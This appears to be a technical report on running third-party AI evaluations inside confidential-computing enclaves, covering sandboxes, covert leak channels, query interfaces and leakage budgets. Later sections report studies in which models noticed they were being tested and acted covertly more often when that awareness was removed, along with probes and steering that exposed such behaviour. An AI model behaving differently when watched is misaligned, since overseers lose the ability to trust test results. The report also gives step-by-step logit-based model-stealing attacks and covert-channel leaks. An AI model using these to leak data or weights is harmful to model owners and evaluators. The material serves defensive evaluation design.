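Turning off replay made the added time nearly eleven times as long. The increase is smaller than in the invented example, probably because some encrypted traffic, such as the prompts and answers, is the same with or without replay.

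The percentages for the hooks understate the slowdown an evaluator would notice, because the baseline is an ordinary machine that has also stopped using replay. Turning off replay made the model 3.6 times slower even without encryption. The time rose from 0.445 seconds with ordinary serving to 2.168 seconds with confidential serving and hooks, almost a factor of five. An evaluator who needs activations from only a few layers could avoid much of this slowdown, because the serving software can turn off replay only for those layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma leave that version to future work.

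## Confining serving code that the evaluator cannot read

Once a prompt reaches the owner's compartment, the serving code can read it. Keeping the prompt secret from the owner then depends on restricting where that code can send data. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*: how to let a program work on a customer's data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. A solution must stop all programs, even malicious ones, from leaking data, but its restrictions may also break some honest programs.

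Lampson's note lists seven possible leaks, and each has a likely equivalent in AI serving:

| Leak in Lampson's note | Equivalent in AI serving |
|---|---|
| The program keeps the data and returns them when its owner next calls it | Prompts left in GPU memory for a later request to retrieve |
| It writes them to a permanent file | A request log |
| It puts them in a temporary file that the owner can open | A cache on a shared disk |
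| It sends them to another of the owner's programs | Telemetry, the performance data that servers report to their operators |
| It encodes them in the bill | Token counts or GPU hours on an invoice |
| It locks and unlocks a file that another program is testing | Taking and releasing anything shared with the owner's other jobs |
| It varies the load on the machine | Varying a server's power draw |

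Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, and it may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are confined in the same way. The customer must also determine in advance everything the owner can learn from the bill or the machine's load, a rule Lampson called *masking*. The customer can calculate the price from a published formula before the work starts, and the operating system can slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until the load matches a pattern chosen beforehand.

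Lampson expected this to be demanding and offered a less demanding option, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the leaks through files and bills with little overhead, but that closing covert channels carried "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Later designs have reduced that penalty, mostly by restricting the kind of work the program does.

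### Three routes out of the serving code

Zhang and colleagues designed Erebor to stop three kinds of leak, all of which apply to serving code. The operating system can read the data, the program can send the data out openly, or the program can encode the data in its requests to the operating system.

The operating system can read the program's memory directly, or mark that memory as shared so that a device can copy it. It can also read the processor's registers whenever an interrupt pauses the program.

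Open sending is the easiest leak to block, and the one that the allowlist in the double-blind pilots mainly addressed.

Signals hidden in a program's requests to the operating system, known as *system calls*, are harder to catch. Serving code often asks for the current time, for example to measure how long an answer took. Dishonest code could ask once to signal a 0 and twice to signal a 1. Each call would be legitimate, so a filter that checked calls one at a time would miss the signal. Some processors also let one program interrupt another directly, and a monitor that controlled only system calls would miss signals sent that way.

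### One request and one reply

Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, block both open sending and hidden signals by taking away system calls altogether. Their sandbox runs on SGX, Intel's older technology for enclaves that hold a single program, and SGX itself keeps the operating system out of the program's memory. Ryoan handles each request as follows:

1. The untrusted program starts and loads its files, with ordinary access to the disk and network.
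2. It signals that it is ready, and Ryoan saves a snapshot of its memory.
3. Ryoan reads the complete request and hands it over. The program can no longer make system calls to the outside, and any files it creates exist only in the enclave's memory.
4. The program produces one reply. Ryoan pads or cuts the reply to a length that depends only on the length of the request.
5. Ryoan restores the snapshot, which erases everything the program stored while handling the request.

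The snapshot makes step 5 fast enough to be practical. In the tests, a virus scanner took 24 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to check an email, so restarting it for every email would have been far too slow.

The program can still signal by choosing when to finish. Hunt and colleagues propose a fixed reply time, which would close this channel, but their prototype does not include one. A less demanding alternative is to allow only a few reply times. With eight, the timing of each reply carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

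Resetting the program makes those bits much less useful, because malicious serving code can then leak only three bits about each prompt. Without resets, the code could use the three bits in every reply to leak the test's most valuable questions. Over 10,000 prompts, that comes to 3,750 bytes, or almost two complete prompts of two kilobytes each.

Repeating a prompt weakens this protection. If the program can use random numbers, it can leak a different, randomly chosen bit each time the same prompt arrives, and eventually the whole prompt. Evaluators often repeat a prompt to see how much a model's answers vary, and the model needs random numbers to vary them. A fixed reply time would be safer for such a test.

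Ryoan slowed programs by anywhere from 27% for image recognition to 419% for a health classifier that did very little computing per request. These figures are approximate because Hunt and colleagues had to simulate some features that Intel's processors did not yet have.

Ryoan's snapshots cover the processor's memory, but a language model keeps most of its working data on GPUs. Resetting a large model after every prompt would need a trusted component that could selectively clear GPU memory. Treating the whole test as one request is more practical. The serving code loads the weights, loses its outside access before the first prompt arrives, and never regains it. After the last answer, the parties shut down the VM and reset the GPUs. Because the serving code isn't reset between prompts, it can accumulate them during the test, which makes it more important that nobody working for the owner can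 observe the timing of individual replies.

### The labels on one prompt

Ryoan uses *information-flow labels* to decide when to confine a program. For example, data labelled $\{M, E\}$ may contain secrets of both the model owner and the evaluator. Each letter is a tag. A program that reads labelled data acquires its tags, and so does everything the program writes afterwards. Each party's code can remove only that party's tag. The sandbox removes a customer's tag only when it delivers data to that customer over an authenticated connection.

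One prompt would pass through an evaluation like this:

| Event | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The serving code loads the weights | $\{M\}$ | It can still use the owner's disk and network |
| The harness sends a prompt | $\{E\}$ | Only confined code may read it |
| The serving code reads the prompt | $\{M, E\}$ | It loses the disk and network |
| The model writes an answer | $\{M, E\}$ | Neither party may have it yet |
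| The owner's code releases the answer | $\{E\}$ | The owner has removed its own tag and cannot remove the evaluator's |
| The sandbox delivers the answer to the harness | None | The sandbox has removed the evaluator's tag |

The prompt taints the whole serving program, including parts that never use it. A count of GPU errors, for example, gets the evaluator's tag because dishonest code could have altered the count to encode the prompt. This is crude, but the sandbox doesn't have to analyse how the hidden code works. The owner can get the error count only if both parties have agreed to an exception.

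The rules also work for more than two parties. Hunt and colleagues imagine the genetic testing company 23andMe sending a customer's data to an Amazon machine-learning service. Amazon's code can remove Amazon's tag but not 23andMe's, so the result must return to 23andMe's code before the customer can receive it. A model owner could use the same arrangement to include another company's safety filter in its serving stack.

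### A second run on dummy data

A program that cannot make system calls cannot hold a conversation, because it cannot send a reply and then wait for the next message. *Pave* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows such programs by running two copies of each, one on the real data and one on dummy data. Only the dummy copy's system calls reach the operating system, so their number and order cannot depend on the real data.

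One example is a program that calculates health insurance premiums. It sends the premium, runs a long, pointless loop if the customer has diabetes, and then sends "Done". Encryption hides the contents of both messages, but anyone who times the gap between them learns the diagnosis. Pave runs a dummy copy of the program on a made-up profile without diabetes, and this copy determines when both messages leave. Pave inserts the premium calculated by the real copy into the first message.

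The customer labels each part of a message separately, marking the health profile as sensitive and the type of coverage as non-sensitive. Both copies get the true coverage type, but only the real copy gets the true profile. The sandbox switches between the copies every few instructions, at points fixed at compile time, to keep them in step.

Park and colleagues prove that this provides a form of noninterference. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be two series of input messages, and write $I_1 =_{NS} I_2$ if they have the same number of messages and the same non-sensitive parts. Let $O_1(n)$ and $O_2(n)$ be the messages the program has sent after $n$ steps. Then

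$$I_1 =_{NS} I_2 \;\Rightarrow\; O_1(n) =_{NS} O_2(n) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Changing only the secret therefore never changes how many messages have left by any given step. A second theorem shows that Pave does not change the output of a program that already had this property. The proofs measure time in program steps rather than seconds, so they do not cover hardware delays. Park and colleagues also assume that the service's owner and the cloud company do not collude, which would be hard to justify if the model owner also ran the cloud.

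In tests on ordinary processors, running the second copy and keeping the two synchronized made users wait 29% to 61% longer. The overhead would be much larger for a large language model. GLM-5.1 would need sixteen H200 GPUs instead of eight, or would run at about half its normal speed.

Language models also break the rule that timing must not depend on the secret, because answer length depends on the prompt. If the answer to the dummy prompt ended after 50 tokens, Pave would send the reply at that point, even if the real answer needed 500. The owner could avoid this by making the model generate the same number of tokens for every prompt and discarding the excess, but then every answer would take as long as the longest.

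### A monitor inside the guest kernel

Like Ryoan, Erebor removes system calls, but it works in a confidential VM and can run ordinary Linux programs with small changes. Its monitor runs in the processor's most privileged mode alongside the operating system's kernel, and prevents the kernel from using some of that mode's powers.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the kernel's most sensitive instructions with calls to the monitor. These instructions change which memory a program can access, share memory with the host or request attestation reports. The VM starts with only the firmware and the monitor, both of which the hardware measures. The monitor then searches the kernel for byte sequences that would form a forbidden instruction, and does not start the kernel if it finds any. The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code, so both parties could read it, and neither would have to trust the kernel.

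A program inside Erebor's sandbox first allocates all its memory, loads its files and creates its threads. The client checks the attestation report and sends data to the monitor over an encrypted connection. After placing the data in the sandbox, the monitor shuts the program down if it makes any system call other than the one for exchanging data with the client. A library inside the sandbox provides temporary files and other basic services. When a hardware interrupt pauses the program, the monitor hides the registers before the kernel takes over. At the end, the monitor pads the output to a fixed length, sends it to the client and fills the sandbox's memory with zeros.

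Erebor slowed the five test programs by 4.5% to 13.2%. The largest slowdown was for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, which ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight processor cores. Loading llama.cpp also took about 50% longer, but that happens only once. The prototype used a local file interface in place of the client's network connection, so these figures exclude network overhead.

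Erebor lets several sandboxes read the same copy of a model, as long as none can write to it. Eight instances of llama.cpp sharing a model this way needed about 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 36. An owner could use this to serve several evaluators from one set of weights while keeping each evaluator's prompts separate.

However, Erebor does not support GPUs. It does not let a sandbox write to memory that the host can read, so the sandbox cannot use the GPU's staging area. A GPU version would need a trusted component, rather than a driver the owner controls, to encrypt the traffic. Erebor also does not cover timing channels or leaks through shared parts of the processor, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that releasing output at fixed intervals would help.

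They also assume that the service provider is curious about clients' data but delivers correct results, partly because clients can compare several providers. An evaluator cannot compare providers, because only one company has the model. Confinement would keep dishonest serving code from leaking the prompts, but it would not ensure that the answers are genuine.

### Enforcement on a separate network device

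Ryoan, Pave and Erebor run the sandbox on the same processor as the code it confines. The two share caches, memory and other hardware, each of which is a possible covert channel. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts a whole machine inside the sandbox and enforces the rules on its network card.

The card is a *data processing unit* (DPU), in effect a small computer with its own processor, memory and network port. It has to be the machine's only network connection. IOValve works as follows:

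1. The customer checks the DPU's attestation and installs the control software on it.
2. The DPU resets the main machine and starts it from a system image that the customer has supplied.
3. Programs on the main machine leave outgoing data in a buffer. The DPU copies data from the buffer at regular intervals, and the main machine has no access to the DPU's memory.
4. The DPU encrypts the data and sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, only to approved machines. If there is nothing to send, it sends a dummy packet.

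Dummy packets make the traffic look the same to someone watching the cable whether the model is working or idle. They serve the same purpose as the pointless disk accesses in Lampson's note.

Copying the data into the DPU's memory first matters because an ordinary network card reads directly from the main machine's memory. A malicious program can overload that memory to delay packets it cannot alter. When Lee and colleagues tested this attack on data read from the main machine's memory, the average time for a small transfer rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily detect. With the data already in the DPU's memory, the average rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

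Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters took 2.1% to 4.1% longer with IOValve. For inference, Lee and colleagues tested only the 8-billion-parameter model, in batches of 1 to 50 prompts. Throughput fell by 0.2% to 8.5%, depending on the batch size, and by 1.4% at the batch size that gave the highest throughput.

The inference test used two machines with one older GPU each and ran without the KV cache, which production servers rely on. With the cache on, the GPUs would exchange smaller messages, for which IOValve's extra delay matters more. Individual messages took at least 77% longer than with a direct connection. The measured inference overhead is encouraging, but it would probably be higher in commercial serving.

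Lee and colleagues consider IOValve less suitable for chatbots, because prompts and answers vary unpredictably in length and padding them all to the same size wastes capacity. An evaluation can avoid this problem by running as a batch job. IOValve can store all the inputs on the DPU before the work starts and hold the results there until it ends. 10,000 prompts of two kilobytes each take up only 20 megabytes. Batching would not work for a test in which each prompt depends on the previous answer, unless the harness also ran inside the sandbox.

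IOValve suits the layout in which the harness and the serving code have separate machines, since the DPU could act as the small program that controls the serving machine's network. But whoever controls the DPU also chooses the system that the main machine starts, so an evaluator who controlled it could install software that copied the weights. The DPU should therefore run only code that both parties have read, and the owner should release the weights only after checking what the main machine has loaded. Lee and colleagues run the main machine without a confidential VM and trust the cloud company's physical security. An owner worried about physical theft would also want confidential computing on that machine, which they did not test with IOValve.

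### Changes to the serving stack

Commercial serving software handles many customers at once and constantly outputs performance data, and both conflict with confinement. Zhang and colleagues needed only small changes to llama.cpp. They replaced the code that read the prompt and printed the answer with calls to the monitor, and deleted a line that wrote the answer to a log file, but commercial software has many more such outputs.

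A *prefix cache* is a KV cache that the server reuses for prompts with the same beginning. If the evaluator shared one with other users, the owner could guess how a test question begins, send the guess as an ordinary request and check whether the reply came unusually fast. The evaluator therefore needs a private cache, which the server wipes after the test. The owner loses little, because test questions rarely begin like other customers' prompts. The main exception is the owner's standard instructions to the model, which the server can process before the first test question arrives.

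*Batching* means running several prompts through the model at once, which uses a GPU much more efficiently. A batch must not include other customers' prompts, because dishonest code could put the evaluator's questions into those customers' answers. Even with honest code, a long test question could noticeably slow their answers. The owner therefore has to dedicate GPUs to the test and lose whatever capacity the evaluator doesn't use. Batching only the evaluator's prompts is safer and recovers most of the efficiency if the harness sends enough of them at once. But Hunt and colleagues warn that a program handling several requests between resets can leak one secret slowly over many replies.

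Serving software may also compile new GPU code when it receives a prompt of a length it has not processed before. Ryoan does not let programs generate code while they run, and in other designs the compiler may need system calls that the sandbox blocks. The owner can run dummy prompts of every permitted length before the test, so that all the code is already compiled. This slows startup but should not affect the test.

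Request logs often contain whole prompts, so the owner should turn them off or keep them in memory that the system erases afterwards. Engineers then cannot investigate a failure using the prompt that caused it, but they can find many problems beforehand with mock prompts. During the test, the serving code can return one of a few fixed error codes to the harness.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that the system saves after a failure. It can contain both the prompts and the weights, so neither party should want one to leave the compartment. The operating system and the GPU driver can each produce dumps, and the owner has to disable both kinds. Without dumps, engineers may be unable to explain a rare crash.

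The crash itself can also carry information. If the owner learns to the nearest second when a day-long test stopped, code designed to leak information can convey $\log_2 86{,}400 \approx 16$ bits through the timing of its crash. Reporting the end of the test only on the hour reduces this to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, with the small drawback that the GPUs may sit idle for up to an hour after the test. Any restarts during the test should stay hidden from the owner, because each one would provide another signal.

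Telemetry can leak far more. If a server reports 100 counters of 32 bits each every 15 seconds, dishonest code could fill them with data and send 2.3 megabytes a day, or more than a thousand two-kilobyte prompts. The owner should turn off telemetry during the test, which also means giving up automatic alarms and software that adds servers when demand rises. Instead, the parties can agree on the number of GPUs in advance, and the harness can raise an alarm if answers stop arriving. Billing a fixed price or charging for reserved GPU hours would reveal nothing new.

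Power consumption is harder to hide. A GPU uses much more electricity when it is working than when it is idle, and whoever operates the building can measure this without access to the enclave. Serving code that signalled one bit per second by varying its power use could send 10.8 kilobytes a day, enough for about fifty 200-character questions. Running dummy prompts in quiet periods would not stop code designed to leak data, because that code controls the GPUs and could skip the prompts. The best protection is for a company independent of the model owner to operate the machine and keep the power readings from the owner.

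## The query interface and how much of the model it exposes

Confinement keeps the evaluator's prompts inside the owner's compartment. The model's answers must still leave it to reach the harness, and every answer reveals something about the model. How much they reveal depends on the *query interface*, the list of messages that the two compartments may exchange. An interface that returns only text reveals much less than one that also returns the model's internal calculations, but it gives the evaluator fewer ways to find out whether the model is dangerous.

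### A narrow interface in detail

Commercial model servers usually accept many optional settings and return detailed error messages. This is convenient for customers but gives a guard a lot to check. A test that needs only text could use five kinds of message:

| Message | Sender | Fields | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Harness | Interface version, number of prompts | Once; up to 10,000 prompts |
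| Prompt | Harness | Sequence number, text, maximum answer length, temperature, random seed | 32 kilobytes of text |
| Answer | Serving code | Sequence number, tokens, reason for stopping | 4,096 tokens; one of two reasons |
| Error | Serving code | Sequence number, error code | One of eight codes |
| End | Harness | None | Once |

The limits are only examples. A *token* is a word or part of a word, temperature sets how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the seed makes the random choices repeatable. The guard rejects any message that has an extra field, exceeds a limit or arrives out of turn.

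Error codes replace free text because an ordinary error message can reveal details of the model. An evaluator who reads "Out of memory while loading layer 61" learns that the model has at least 61 layers. A code chosen from a set of eight carries at most three bits. The guard also releases answers in the order of the prompts. If it released each answer as soon as it was ready, the order could reveal to the harness how the owner's software groups prompts.

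Both parties need a log in case of a dispute, for example if the evaluator says that 200 answers never arrived. The guard can record each message's number, type, length and hash, and include the previous entry in each new hash, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Each hash should also cover a random number that only the evaluator receives. Otherwise the owner could guess a test question, hash it and look for a match in the log.

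The evaluator can have the full log after the test, but the owner cannot, because dishonest serving code could encode secret prompts in the lengths of its answers. With 4,096 possible lengths, each answer would carry 12 bits, and a log of 10,000 answers would give the owner 15 kilobytes, or about seven two-kilobyte prompts. The owner's copy should contain only the final hash and a statement that every message stayed within the limits. In a dispute, the evaluator can disclose the relevant entries, and the owner can check them against the final hash.

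### The ladder of access

Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs, and white-box access covers the full activations, weights and architecture. Grey-box access falls in between. Source code, training data and the owner's test results count separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

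The levels of access are not defined consistently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's raw reasoning as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on the same taxonomy but puts raw reasoning one level higher. An agreement between an owner and an evaluator should therefore list the exact signals the interface returns, not just name a level.

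**Text.** An evaluator who sees only a model's text output can find out whether the model will help with a cyberattack, and whether it could if the owner removed its safeguards. Text is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot cover the vast number of possible prompts, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The main risk to the owner is *distillation*, training another model to imitate the answers. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. A test of ordinary size would probably produce too little text to be much use for distillation, and if the model is already on sale, a competitor can buy the same text.

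Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. The raw trace can help an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do a task or has decided not to. It may also contain remarks such as "this looks like a test". But it shows how the model solves problems, so it is probably more useful for distillation than the answers alone.

The interface can return **top log-probabilities**, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its most likely next tokens. These make measurements more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing answer B to a multiple-choice question. Asking 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but the log-probability gives the exact figure in one run. If the model reasons before answering, the figure holds only for that reasoning, so the evaluator still has to repeat the question.

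**Full logits** are the raw scores that the model gives every token in its vocabulary and then converts into probabilities. They let an evaluator see how close the model came to a dangerous answer that was not among the top few. They also reveal the size of part of the model and, with some work, the contents of its last layer.

**Activations**, the numbers passed between a model's layers, can show things the model does not write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while *probes*, simple detectors applied to the activations, found unstated awareness in 6.5%.

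Activations can also give away the weights. Much of the work in a layer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. Suppose the harness sees both the vector $x$ that goes into one of these multiplications and the vector $y = Wx$ that comes out. If it collects as many independent pairs as $x$ has entries and puts them side by side in matrices $X$ and $Y$, then

$$Y = WX \quad \text{and so} \quad W = YX^{-1}.$$

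For vectors of 8,192 numbers, 8,192 tokens would be enough, or about a dozen pages of text. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact. The owner can make copying much harder by offering activations only between whole layers, because each layer also contains non-linear steps that this method cannot undo.

An evaluator with steering access can change activations while the model runs. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, partly because an attacker could plant a backdoor. That danger is smaller in an enclave that runs a temporary copy of the model, because the changes disappear when the enclave shuts down. The evaluator could still use steering to turn off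 safeguards during the test.

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some other number in the model changed slightly. An evaluator can use gradients to find prompts or internal changes that defeat a safeguard, without guessing. But the gradient of a single matrix multiplication with respect to its input consists of the weights themselves. If a logit is $z_i = w_i \cdot g$, where $g$ is the vector entering the last layer, its gradient with respect to $g$ is $w_i$, one row of the last layer's weights. Gradients with respect to the prompt are safer for the owner because they combine the effects of all the layers.

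Fine-tuning goes further than any of these, because it changes the weights.

### A leakage budget

The owner can put a ceiling on what the harness learns by adding up the size of everything it receives. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, which take up about one terabyte. It has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 80 layers that pass on 8,192 numbers each. Choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. If the logits and activations are 16-bit numbers, a test that generates a million tokens produces:

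| Signal | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 17 bits | 2.1 megabytes |
| Top five log-probabilities | 165 bits | 21 megabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Full logits | 256 kilobytes | 256 gigabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 1.3 terabytes |

Extracting the weights as text would take about 470,000 such tests, even if someone had tampered with the serving code so that it output only the weights. The full logits from four tests would be large enough in principle to hold the weights, and all the activations from one test would be larger than the whole model.

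The size of the data is only an upper limit, however, and it can mislead in both directions. Most of the 256 gigabytes of logits is redundant, because each set of 128,000 logits is the product of the last layer and a vector of just 8,192 numbers. Apart from rounding, somebody could rebuild all 256 gigabytes from 16 gigabytes of these vectors and the last layer, which takes up about another gigabyte.

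Even a few bytes can be valuable. A model's width fits in two bytes, and competitors could use it to estimate the model's total size. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that the size of the weights or the serving code can itself be highly sensitive.

### What logits reveal

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that outsiders could extract a model's width and last layer through an ordinary commercial interface. The last layer computes

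$$z = Wg,$$

where $g$ is a vector of $h$ numbers, $W$ is a matrix, and $z$ contains one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The number $h$ is the model's *hidden width*, and it is usually much smaller than $l$. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, $h$ was 8,192 and $l$ was 32,000.

Imagine a tiny model with three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden width of two. Each set of logits is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one flat plane, because the model has only two numbers to vary. Anyone who plots enough points will see the plane and know that the width is two. The attack does the same in more dimensions:

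1. Send more than $h$ random prompts and collect the full logits for each.
2. Put the logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, so the rank of $Q$ (the number of independent directions in it) is at most $h$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, which separates these directions and measures how much the data vary along each one.
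4. Count the directions with a clearly non-zero size. This gives $h$.
5. Keep those $h$ columns of $U\Sigma$. They equal $WG$ for some unknown square matrix $G$, so they are the last layer in a different coordinate system.

Nobody can completely remove the uncertainty about coordinates, because every logit would stay the same if the owner rotated all the hidden vectors and rotated $W$ to compensate. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that rotations (including reflections) can be the only uncertainty left, because most models scale their hidden vectors to a fixed length just before the last layer.

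Commercial interfaces did not return full logits, but some returned the top five log-probabilities and let customers add a *logit bias*, a number that makes a chosen token more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push any token $i$ into the top five. If $R$ is the token that was already the most likely, $B$ is the bias and $y$ stands for the log-probabilities that come back, then

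$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

One query reveals four tokens in this way, and repeating it with other tokens fills in the rest. Extracting the last layers of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage cost $4 and $12. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by a separate team, estimated that width at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

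Google and OpenAI restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias before the attack became public in March 2024, according to the attackers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a different token comes first and work out the logits from that. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. An evaluation interface that returns top log-probabilities should also leave out the logit bias.

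Owners who want to offer full logits can add random noise, but this protects the last layer better than it protects the width. On a toy model, Khilar found that the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, while the width remained visible even when the noise was as large as the logits. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising the width by adding fake dimensions to the last layer. They made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024.

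The method does not extend to the rest of the model, because the deeper layers contain non-linear steps. Khilar shows that some of the deeper weights may be impossible to find from the outputs. In one matrix of the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could change without affecting any output. It is not yet known whether this holds for real models. Even if it does, it does not protect the weights when the harness also receives activations.

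According to *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, the same calculations can detect that a company has silently changed its model. An evaluator might be able to use the leak to compare the model in the enclave with the one on sale, provided the public interface still reveals enough.

### What the harness receives and what it takes out

The harness can receive 256 gigabytes of logits without leaking them, as long as they stay inside the enclave. The parties can therefore set one limit on how much data the harness receives and another on how much leaves the enclave with the results.

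If the harness receives full logits for a million tokens but may release only 100 scores between 0.0 and 100.0, each given to one decimal place, then each score has 1,001 possible values and all 100 together carry at most 125 bytes. A dishonest harness could run Carlini and colleagues' attack inside the enclave and recover the model's one-gigabyte last layer, but it would need more than 8 million such sets of scores to leak it. It could still leak the model's hidden width in two scores.

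If the owner wants to hide the model's width, the harness must never receive anything that reveals it. Otherwise, a confined harness can safely receive much more data than an ordinary customer could.

Confining the harness takes the same measures as confining the serving code. Its results can leave only through a guard that checks their form and releases them at a fixed time. Existing sandboxes such as Erebor would suit the harness, since it rarely needs a GPU. The owner should also keep a running total of the bytes released over repeated tests. Eighty tests with 125 bytes of results each could carry 10 kilobytes, enough to leak a long set of confidential instructions to the model.

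Evaluators often want to read the model's answers as well as the scores. Trask and colleagues' general design gives the evaluator only aggregate results, but in the Gemini pilot AVERI's staff read and judged the answers themselves. The guard could copy the answers directly to the evaluator so that the harness cannot alter them. However, a harness that can choose new prompts during the test could still leak secret activations by encoding them as words and asking the model to repeat them, which would send them out of the enclave as an ordinary answer. The parties can prevent this by fixing all the prompts before the test starts. Otherwise, they should count every released token as 17 bits against the results budget.

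### The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

Pour Demain, the think tank that tested GLM-5.1 in an enclave, has proposed a standard interface for tests that need more than text. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that gives the evaluator analytical signals without the raw weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" that limits what can leave. McCann-Sayles and Verma list the signals as captured activations, steering, gradients with respect to the input, and *expert routing*. Some models divide some of their layers into specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Routing data record which ones.

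Such an interface could reveal less by returning measurements of the activations in place of the activations themselves. A simple probe is a vector $p$ that points in the direction associated with some concept, such as being tested. Its score for a token with activations $a$ is the dot product

$$s = p \cdot a = p_1a_1 + p_2a_2 + \dots + p_ha_h.$$

The score is two bytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for one layer's activations. Ten probes over a million tokens produce 20 megabytes, about as much as the top five log-probabilities. The number of probes needs a limit, because a harness with 8,192 independent probes on one layer could solve for all 8,192 activations.

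The evaluator also has to find the right direction. One simple method is to subtract the average activations for prompts that look like ordinary use from the average for prompts that look like tests. The owner's compartment could calculate this difference and apply it as a probe, so the harness would receive only the scores. But the evaluator would then have to trust the owner's hidden code to calculate the scores correctly.

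*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that the confidential computing hardware is ready for production use but that the interface still has to be built and tested. The GLM-5.1 test showed that tools for reading activations can run in an enclave, though slowly. But anyone can download GLM-5.1's weights, so the test could not show whether an owner with secrets to protect would accept the arrangement.

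### The debate about access

Charnock and colleagues would match the depth of access to the risk. Their access levels also cover how much the owner tells the evaluator about the model:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the owner | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
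| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

They intend the levels to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify. They also stress how much time evaluators get. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time would probably struggle to build good probes, so deeper access would be less useful.

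Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks black-box tests are becoming unreliable because models notice they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In an experiment with OpenAI on the o3 model, removing thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model, see its raw reasoning and activations, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If the owner's staff used other kinds of access in their own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the equivalent unless the owner can show that the evaluators don't need it.

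These results are good evidence that text-only tests can underestimate bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that evaluators need access to all of a model's internals. The o3 experiment involved editing the model's written reasoning, which an interface could allow without revealing any activations. Probe scores might provide much of the other information evaluators need. Apollo is also an evaluator, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

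Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, consulted 39 experts and rated each kind of model access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rated the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for querying it, but they describe the ratings as only indicative.

The ratings cover each kind of access by itself, and the report treats enclaves and "no-export environments" separately, as remedies. Letting a harness read activations when it can release only 125 bytes should therefore carry a much lower risk of theft than the rating suggests. RUSI's summary of the report also recommends that security concerns not impede "safety-critical evaluation".

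Owners have other objections that an enclave addresses less well. One is that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues would rely on confidentiality agreements and on giving evaluators only the information they need. An enclave helps limit that information because the evaluator's staff see only the results, but a description of a model's design can be short enough to be included in those results.

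Owners also worry about misuse. A malicious evaluator could ask a version of the model without safeguards for help with a cyberattack, or leak a way to bypass the safeguards. The model could not attack anything from inside an enclave with no network, but the answers that leave the enclave could include instructions for an attack. For the most dangerous subjects, the harness could grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the scores. The evaluator could not then check individual answers and would have to rely on its automatic grading.

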